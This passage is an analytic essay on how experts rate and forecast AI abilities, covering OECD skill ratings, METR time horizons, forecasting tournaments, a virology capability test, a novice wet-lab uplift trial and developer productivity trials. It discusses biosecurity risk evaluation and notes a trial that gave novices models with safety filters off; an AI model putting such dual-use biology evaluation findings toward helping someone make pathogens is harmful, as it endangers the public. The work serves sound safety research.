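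The second panel rated 57 literacy questions and 56 numeracy questions in an online survey. For each question, the OECD asked, "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out this task?" The experts could choose 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or "Don't know". Ten days later they met online for four hours to discuss the results, and afterwards they could change their answers.

The experts had to imagine a team with a year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test, and rate the system it could build rather than any existing product. Nobody then built such a system, so the ratings are hard to check directly.

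The OECD counted expert ratings of 75% and 100% as Yes, counted 0% and 25% as No, and ignored all others. It treated a question as one that AI could answer if most of the ratings it counted were Yes. By this method, AI could answer 80% of the literacy questions and 66% of the numeracy questions, while the average adult would get 50% of the literacy questions and 57% of the numeracy questions right.

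Majority voting is easy to understand, but it hides close votes. If experts split six to five in favour of AI on every question, majority voting gives AI a score of 100%, while averaging the votes gives 55%. Many of the numeracy votes were about that close.

| | 2016 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy questions AI could answer | 55% | 80% |
| Average size of the majority, literacy | 75% | 78% |
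| Numeracy questions AI could answer | about 80% | 66% |
| Average size of the majority, numeracy | 74% | 62% |

A 62% majority is almost exactly what chance would produce. About 13 experts gave a definite answer to a typical numeracy question, and if 13 people toss coins, the larger side averages about 61%. Five of the experts thought AI could do almost none of the numeracy test and four thought it could do nearly all of it, so their votes largely cancelled out even though they weren't guessing.

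### Why the experts disagreed

In the discussion, both groups of experts accepted that narrow systems could solve the test questions and that no general system yet existed, but they differed over which kind of system they were meant to rate. In one numeracy item, test-takers use a salesperson's mileage log to work out how much the company owes her for her last trip. Some experts rated AI highly on this item because they reasoned that a team could train a system on similar tables. Others gave it a low rating because they doubted that any single system could handle this question and all the other graphs, maps and pictures in the test.

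The OECD then recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning and gave them clearer instructions, with nine sample questions to show the range of the test. They understood the task but still disagreed. Three gave middling to high ratings because they thought the field was moving so fast that a year's work would probably succeed. The fourth gave low ratings because existing systems could not do the test, although he agreed that AI probably would within a year.

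Baret and colleagues report that experts often explained during meetings how they would now change a judgement, but none of the original 11 went back to the survey to revise their ratings. The published percentages therefore leave out much of what the experts learned from each other, even though this learning was the main reason for meeting.

### An impossible decline

The rise in the literacy ratings makes sense, because language models improved greatly between the two rounds. But the numeracy ratings fell by 14 percentage points even though computers had not become worse at arithmetic, and the OECD itself calls this drop implausible.

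Part of the explanation is that the panel had changed. Among the six experts who took part in both rounds, the share of medium-hard numeracy questions that a majority thought AI could solve rose from 54% to 93%. But one of the six, Vasile Rus, who works on natural language processing, rated AI at 70% on numeracy in 2016 and at 2% in 2021, because the second time he imagined a much more general system. His reading of the instructions hid most of the increase in the six experts' average rating, which rose from 58% to 67% but would have risen from 56% to 80% without him.

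When a survey is repeated to track AI progress, experts may have raised their standard for what counts as being able to do a task. Their ratings can then stay level or fall even though the systems have improved.

### Ratings against scores

The best comparison of the OECD's ratings with a real model uses science questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. Twelve of the regular experts rated AI on these questions in 2022. To enlarge the group, the OECD contacted about 189 other people, but only 33 completed the survey, and 15 of those were graduate students. More than half of the experienced researchers offered €800 took part, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report.

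The larger group gave somewhat lower ratings, for example 45% instead of 56% on the hardest questions, but both groups ranked the questions in the same order of difficulty. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* concludes that the extra experts were not worth the cost. That seems reasonable, although people who agree to fill in a long survey for €800 may differ from the many who declined.

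Researchers then gave 16 of the questions to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and it answered 12 correctly. The experts had been confident about 11 of those 12 and had given the twelfth an average rating of 47%. Of the four it got wrong, the experts had rated two as more likely than not to be solvable, at 55% and 62%. The OECD takes this as a sign that experts can assess current AI correctly.

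If a rating above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the experts were right on 13 of 16 questions. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have been right on 12 by predicting success every time. The experts' wrong ratings were close to 50%, where most of a well-calibrated person's wrong ratings should be, but 16 questions are too few to show much skill. The comparison with GPT-3.5 may also be unfair to the experts, because they were rating a hypothetical system that a team had adapted to the test, and GPT-3.5 had not been adapted.

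Other scores allow only a loose comparison because they come from different tests. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-3.5 answered 73% of a set of PISA reading questions, not far from the 80% that the panel expected on adult literacy. Schleicher's *ChatGPT and PISA* reports that OpenAI's technology scored 28% on PISA mathematics tasks in March 2022 and 46% a year later, below the 66% that the panel expected on adult numeracy. PISA mathematics may simply be harder than the adult numeracy test. If that doesn't explain the gap, the panel was too optimistic about numeracy, where its members disagreed most, and about right on literacy, where they agreed.

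### The AI Capability Indicators

By then the OECD had decided to rely less on expert ratings because they were slow and expensive to collect. Baret and colleagues also note that the experts kept citing existing AI tests to justify their answers, so it seemed simpler to use the tests. The OECD published a trial version of the resulting AI Capability Indicators in June 2025.

The OECD lists nine indicators: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that computers solved long ago, such as finding a web page, and a system at level 5 can do everything people can do in that area. On each indicator, AI as a whole gets the highest level at which at least one system performs robustly and reliably.

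About 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the OECD's scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The OECD explains that the middle levels often have standard tests, while the higher levels cover abilities that nobody has properly tested, so experts supplied estimates for them. A reader who sees AI at level 3 on one scale and level 2 on another may therefore be comparing a test result with an expert estimate.

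This could also bias the comparison between abilities. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, AI does best in language, vision and data analysis and worse in social intelligence, creativity and physical tasks. Language and vision have had good tests for decades, while social interaction and creativity have hardly any. AI may well be worse at social interaction and creativity, but some of the difference may come from missing evidence, because a cautious panel that has to find performance robust and reliable will hesitate to give a high level where no test can show it.

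The OECD finished the ratings in November 2024, so they describe much weaker systems than today's. It planned a first update for early 2026 and a monthly survey of experts on abilities that public tests do not cover. As models improve, more of the interesting changes will happen at the levels where ratings depend on judgement.

### How well examiners predict difficulty

Panels have much more experience of predicting how people will do on a test. William Angoff, an American specialist in educational testing, described the best-known procedure in 1971, and examining bodies still use versions of it to set pass marks. Each panel member imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass, and estimates the probability that this candidate will answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the panel's average estimates:

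pass mark = Σᵢ (average estimate for question i)

If the averages for three questions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the pass mark is 1.8 out of 3.

Summing the estimates cancels most of the random error but not a bias that the examiners share. Suppose ten examiners rate 100 questions, and each estimate has an independent random error of about 15 percentage points. The pass mark will typically be wrong by only about half a mark. But if the examiners all overestimate the candidate by five percentage points per question, the pass mark will be five marks too high.

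In *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998), Impara and Plake tested the method's main assumption, that judges can estimate how borderline test-takers will do on each question. They asked 26 teachers to estimate how their own pupils would do on each question of a district science test, which ought to be about as easy as this kind of judgement gets. The teachers predicted the results of the whole class better than those of the borderline pupils, but neither set of estimates was very accurate.

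Many examining bodies show their panels how real candidates did and let them revise their estimates. Clauser and colleagues (2009) tested this with panels for an American medical licensing examination, in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*. They gave the panelists correct figures for some questions and altered figures for others. The panelists changed their estimates substantially in both cases, so they had little independent knowledge to help them notice a wrong figure. A panel that revises its estimates this way will look accurate when the data are good, but most of that accuracy comes from the data.

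Predicting difficulty for AI is even harder, because a question that is easy for people may be hard for a machine. In one question on the OECD's numeracy test, people count the bottles in a picture. Nearly every adult can do it, but in 2016 the experts gave it their lowest rating, because the packaging hid many of the bottles from the vision systems of the time. A model may fail such a question even if its arithmetic is good. In 2021 the numeracy panel expected AI to do slightly worse on the easiest questions than on the next level up.

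### How long would a person take?

METR's time horizon also depends on judgements of difficulty, because some of its task lengths are estimates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, used measured human times for 148 of its 169 tasks and researchers' estimates for the other 21. METR still allows such estimates. It has most reason to use them for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models, because paying several experts to spend days on the same problem is expensive.

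An estimate of a task's difficulty can depend heavily on which worker the estimator imagines doing it. Kwa, West and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If one estimator has a maintainer in mind and another a capable newcomer, their estimates can differ by a factor of ten without either having misjudged the task.

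The effect on the result depends on the pattern of the errors. In simplified form, METR's curve gives a model with horizon h this probability of completing a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula depends only on the ratio t/h. If every task length is twice what it should be, every horizon will be twice what it should be as well. The time that horizons take to double will not change, which fits ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

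Errors that affect only the long tasks change the trend. Older models' horizons depend mostly on short tasks, which people have timed. If the estimates for long tasks are 50% too high, the older horizons will be about right and the newest ones up to 50% too high. With horizons doubling every four months, a 50% error would add a little over two months of apparent progress.

The errors might also grow steadily with task length, so that a task of true length t gets an estimate proportional to t^a instead of t. The measured horizon would then be proportional to h^a, where h is the true horizon, and the measured doubling time would be the true one divided by a. With a = 1.5, a fourfold improvement would look like an eightfold one, and a doubling time of six months would look like four months.

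Kwa, West and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems for which annotators had estimated completion times without timing anyone. The time horizon doubled in less than three months on these problems, compared with about seven months on METR's own tasks. The researchers suspected that the annotators had underestimated the easy problems more than the hard ones, which would make the horizon seem to grow faster than it did.

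That probably explains only part of the difference. To explain all of it, a would have to be at least 2.3, and the estimates for two problems whose real lengths differed by a factor of ten would then differ by a factor of about 200. Models may also have improved unusually quickly on this popular test, perhaps because developers trained on similar problems. Either way, an analyst who had only the estimated lengths would have reported progress more than twice as fast.

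### Milestones and expert help

Task lengths don't help if a model never completes the task. A model that fails 100 times out of 100 may have a 1% chance of success or a one-in-a-billion chance, and the difference matters if the task is dangerous. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate such small chances in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

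Their first method divides a task into milestones, estimates the chance of passing each one from a starting point where the model has already passed the earlier ones, and multiplies:

P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × …

Suppose a task has two steps and the model has a 5% chance at each, so its real chance of completing the task is 0.25%. In 100 complete attempts, it has a 78% chance of never succeeding, in which case the tester learns very little. If the tester instead runs each step 100 times, the chance that at least one step has no successes is about 1%, and the variance of the estimate is roughly a tenth as large.

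The saving depends on there being only one route to the goal. Other researchers later checked the method on ten tasks they had built with clear steps, running each task and each step 100 times. The estimates were close to the real success rates when an attempt counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order. When they counted any attempt that ended with the right answer, the estimates were too low, and for seven of the ten tasks the real rate was outside the 97.5% confidence interval.

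The models bypassed the milestones by skipping steps, guessing an intermediate answer and carrying on, or solving a problem by an unexpected route. In one case, a model worked in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour. The list of milestones depends on expert judgement, and the experts had not thought of every route. Such omissions are a serious problem in a safety test because they make a model look less capable than it is.

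If a model got stuck at a milestone, Phuong and colleagues let an expert help. At each step the model proposed several actions, ranked by how likely it was to take them, and the expert chose the first that seemed useful. Choosing the action in position i multiplied the estimated chance of success by

1 / (i(i + 1))

which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The expert's help thus became a number, but not a believable probability. Suppose that a model's first choice is right at every one of ten steps, so that it never needs the expert. The formula still halves its chance ten times and gives it one chance in 1,024. Adding a trivial step at the end, such as printing a greeting, would halve it again. The score may help to compare models on the same task, but it says little about how often a model would succeed alone.

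### When the experts are the answer key

For some abilities, nobody has a right answer to compare with the model's. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge AI safety research by showing them 92 pairs of research proposals and asking which was better. Experts' verdicts served as the answer key. The best model agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human.

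The 77% gives an idea of how noisy the key is. Suppose that each pair has a truly better proposal, that the human and the key are each right with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

and q is about 0.87. On these assumptions the key is wrong for about 12 of the 92 pairs, and a perfect judge of research would score only 87%. If experts tend to make the same mistakes, the key could be worse than this.

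But noise in the key explains little of the model's poor result. A model that was right 64% of the time would score about 60% against such a key, so correcting for the noise adds only four points. The small number of pairs matters more, because the 95% confidence interval for a score of 60% on 92 pairs runs from about 50%, which is chance level, to about 70%.

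## Forecasts of AI performance compared with results

Forecasts are easier to check than verdicts on research proposals. Experts have mostly underestimated AI models' test scores, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, they overestimated how much the models would help people.

### Scores that came early

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had forecasters compete to predict the best scores that models would reach by June 2022. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected about 13%, and the best model got 50%. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, they expected 57%, and the best model got just under 68%.

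In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given the scores that models later achieved a probability of 21% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 44% on the reading test QuALITY. The superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

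Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about one in 500 for the experts and one in 32,000 for the superforecasters. These figures overstate how wrong both groups were, because the four outcomes were not independent. The same general progress raised all the scores, so anyone who underestimated it would miss all four.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across the 38 questions that had an answer by then, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than a rule that extended the current trend.

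The Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

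The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks comes from a test with only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment under the post. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 15% to 58%. Earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but the test is too small to show by how much.

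In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters for the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the longest horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the amount experts expected over eight months.

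Judging by their median forecasts, the experts seem to have gone wrong by extending an old trend for a few months and then assuming that progress would slow sharply. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had reported in 2025. A doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours. The median expert also put the first eight-hour horizon in 2030, which implies that a doubling after 2026 would take two and a half years or more.

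Cotra's January forecast for the 50% horizon also seemed clearly too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls suspecting a year earlier that language models were the wrong tool for forecasting. But in July 2026 the Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test.

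Longer-range predictions have no outcomes yet, but forecasters keep moving the predicted dates earlier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Sarma and colleagues also warn that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to measure anyone's calibration properly.

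### A group that guessed well

Some forecasters have done much better. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to predict the best scores of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
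|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Of the forecasters' five predictions, two were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The forecasters had some help, because OpenAI's o3 had just raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified, and the organisers added those figures to the survey a few weeks after it opened.

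Half of these forecasters expected machines to outdo human workers at everything by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that they forecast the scores about as well as those who expected it later. Expecting fast progress helps a forecaster in a fast year, but the shorter forecasting period may matter more. These forecasters were looking one year ahead, while the 2022 contestants were looking two or three years ahead, long enough for a small error in the growth rate to build up.

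A forecast can also seem wrong because the test changed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR measured on two versions of its task collection. On average, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.6. Someone who correctly predicted an eightfold rise on the old version would seem to have guessed too low, because the new version would show a roughly twelvefold rise. A change in the test can't explain a jump from 13% to 50% on an unchanged set of mathematics problems.

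### The virology test

Underestimating an AI's ability has worse consequences when the ability is dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 worked both on biosecurity and in laboratories. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

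The Institute then asked how that figure would change if AI gained particular abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of fixing practical problems in virology experiments. The median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the original figure, if a model could do this in early 2026. Most participants thought no model would do so until after 2030.

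SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the test in April 2025. They developed its 322 questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Virologists who could search the internet correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% overall and beat 94% of the virologists on their own subjects, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The Institute and SecureBio also compared o3 with the teams and found that o3 already matched the best team.

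The experts' forecasts were at least five years too late, because the event they were predicting happened within months of their answers. Part of the error came from misjudging what models could already do. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that the best score on the text-only part of the test had risen more than fourfold among models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Anyone following those scores would have had reason to choose an earlier date.

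It is tempting to conclude that the risk is now 1.5%. The experts' own figures would seem to require it. Call the condition C and the risk without it r. An expert who is consistent must have

0.3% = P(C) × 1.5% + (1 − P(C)) × r

Since r can't be negative, P(C) can be at most 20%. When C happens, this expert should move from 0.3% to 1.5%.

Later in 2025, well after the result for o3 was public, the Institute asked 77 people, most of them biosecurity experts or superforecasters, a similar question about 2028. Their median forecast was again 0.3%. This was a different panel, and some of its members may not have known about o3. The question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage, which should, if anything, have raised the figure.

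Another possibility is that the 1.5% reflects more than the risk caused by AI matching top virologists. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a known flaw in conditional forecasts, which mix what a condition causes with what it is a sign of. An expert who imagines AI matching top virologists years ahead of schedule may also imagine AI that is unexpectedly good at everything else, including guiding a beginner through lab work. o3 showed only that a model could pass the test. The first panel also thought that safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. Its median risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if developers also protected their models and DNA suppliers had to screen orders. So the o3 result shows clearly that the experts' predicted dates were wrong, but it is a poor reason to multiply their risk estimate by five.

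### Novices in the laboratory

A trial can test whether a model that passes the virology test could help a beginner. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Both groups could search the internet. The researchers blocked one group's access to language models and let the other use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

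The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no instruction in biology. They had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

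Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no sign that models helped people finish, but there were only nine successes, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

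Other results favoured the group with models. In that group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and success came about six days sooner. The difference in success rates had a one-sided p-value of 0.059. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025, though this was one of several comparisons. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it should count for less. Together, these results suggest a modest benefit that had not led to finished work after eight weeks.

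The models were most useful for tasks that people can do step by step. Assembling DNA required exact sequences, and the models often got these wrong. People with models ordered their first materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had models became less convinced that the models were helping. Participants without models, who unlike the first group got no feedback on the question, became more convinced that models would have helped.

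### Who came closest

Before the trial's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them, using the trial as a seed question on biological risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts. The trial's designers had also assumed success rates when deciding how many people to recruit.

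| | Internet only | With models | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The forecasts were defensible for the internet group but not for the model group. If the internet group's true success rate were 12%, five or fewer of its 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. If the model group's true rate were 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be below one in a million, and even at the superforecasters' 16% it would be about 0.4%. These calculations test only the medians. A forecaster who gave a wide range around 27% might have given some probability to the observed 5%.

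The trial is much less decisive about the relative benefit. The full panel's medians imply that models would multiply success by 2.3, which is inside the confidence interval. The panel badly overestimated how many novices would succeed with models, but it may have been roughly right about the multiplier. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, yet their medians imply the smallest multiplier, 1.3, which is close to Hong and colleagues' later estimate of 1.4.

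The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and got a p-value of 0.065 for the model group and 0.179 for the internet group. They also compared superforecasters with the two kinds of expert and got p-values of 0.239 and 0.727. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the samples.

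Their list of the most accurate people is somewhat stronger evidence. The 15 people who scored highest on 12 questions about the trial included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, the top 15 would include no virologists about 1.5% of the time. However, the cut-off at 15 was arbitrary, and all 12 questions concerned the same trial.

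Superforecasters may have done better than the experts on the laboratory trial partly because they tend to give low numbers. Their figures were lower than the experts', and the outcome was low. They had also given lower probabilities on the AI questions from 2022, but those outcomes were high, so they did worse. A habit of caution would produce both results without any special insight into laboratories. Superforecasters aren't always more cautious than experts, however, since in spring 2026 they expected an eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than the experts did.

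### Why the errors point in opposite directions

A common explanation is that experts misjudge how test performance translates into practical help. People who underestimate how good models are should also underestimate how much the models can help, unless something else raises the second estimate. They might be assuming that users can put all of a model's knowledge into practice. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that existing tests leave out physical bottlenecks that sceptics consider important.

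A trial on screens supports this. In Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models answered biology questions about four times as accurately as those without, and on several tests they beat experts. The benefit was small on one long virology task, probably because every participant had received a key research paper, according to the study. The improvement was about a factor of four on screen but perhaps only 1.4 at the bench. The two trials differed in tasks, models and participants, but those differences probably do not explain the whole gap.

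Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop. Specialists write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work, for example. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have helped.

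The forecasting panel and the trial's designers also overestimated how many people would succeed at the laboratory work using the internet alone. If the panel had known the internet group's actual rate of 6.6% and applied its own multiplier for AI, it would have predicted about 15% with models instead of 27%. By this estimate, a little over half of the panel's error came from overestimating success without AI. Growing cells was easier than the designers expected, and the other two tasks were harder.

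The rest of the error may not be specific to AI either. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science. Forecasters know that somebody thought the treatment worth testing, and may take that as a sign that it works.

Forecasters were also predicting different quantities for the tests and the laboratory trial. For a test, the quantity is the best score that any model will reach, so a single developer with a new method can determine the result. The trial measured how many ordinary people succeeded within eight weeks. Forecasters who think mainly about a typical model and a talented user would guess too low on the tests and too high on the trial.

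The AI Digest survey shows that practical results can exceed forecasts. Its forecasters predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue is a result outside a test, but it measures what customers will pay, which is only a rough guide to what the models do for them. The same forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological risk to "high", which it did. That rating is OpenAI's own judgement, so it can't show whether the forecasters had underestimated how much the models help novices.

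The best way to choose between these explanations would be to repeat the laboratory trial with newer models and more experienced users. After learning the first result, the Institute's panel predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a gap of about one person in a group of 77. The first trial's confidence interval for that group runs from about 2% to 13%, so the forecasters agree far more closely than their evidence warrants.

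## Self-reported productivity compared with timed work

People who use AI every day can't check their own estimates of the time it saves, because they don't know how long the same work would have taken without it. They still ought to be better judges of how much it helps them than a panel predicting how strangers will do in a laboratory. METR has run two trials comparing programmers' work with and without AI. The first gave a clear result about self-reports. The second had problems because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

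### Sixteen developers and a coin toss

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin for each job to decide whether the developer was free to use any AI tools or had to work without them. Listing the jobs before the toss matters because people using AI may be more inclined to split one job into three, which would make them look more productive if productivity were measured by the number of jobs completed.

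The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long each task took, and at the end they estimated how much AI had changed their completion times. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on the time taken |
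|---|---|
| 34 economists, predicting | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts, predicting | 38% shorter |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| The developers, after the tasks | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even at the bottom of that range, the developers' final estimate would be wrong by 22 percentage points.

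A direct comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the coin had assigned slightly harder tasks to AI. The developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes by hand, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means 19% longer.

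The developers knew how long each task had taken, and the measured result comes from their own time records. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the developers' records showed 24%. But the developers overestimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and a developer who thought AI had cut the time by 20% would estimate that the task would have taken 149 minutes without it.

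Their forecasts were still useful for comparing tasks. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for those done without it. AI did not slow them down on the one-third of tasks where they had expected it to help most. They resembled the doctors who could tell which patients were more likely to have pneumonia but overestimated the probability for all of them.

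The developers' failure to notice the slowdown is not very surprising. Each did only about eight tasks with AI allowed and eight without, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours, so a difference of a fifth would be hard to see. AI may also have made the work easier without making it faster. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended.

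### Old tools and a lasting problem

The trial is now out of date as evidence about AI tools. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and by May 2026 METR was writing that coding agents could complete some projects that would take a person days or weeks. Even in 2025, the slowdown applied to developers working on large, old codebases they knew very well. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

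The evidence about self-report has held up better, because developers still don't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. The size of the error may have changed, though. Developers can tell without an experiment that AI has cut a week's work to an afternoon, but it is much harder for them to tell a 20% saving from a 20% loss.

METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same workers, using the same measure. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that self-reported and vendor-reported gains are the highest and independent measurements the lowest, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. But those figures come from different people using different tools, so errors in self-report may explain only part of the gap.

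### The trial that developers avoided

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in a wider range of projects, and METR again chose at random whether each task would be done with or without AI. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

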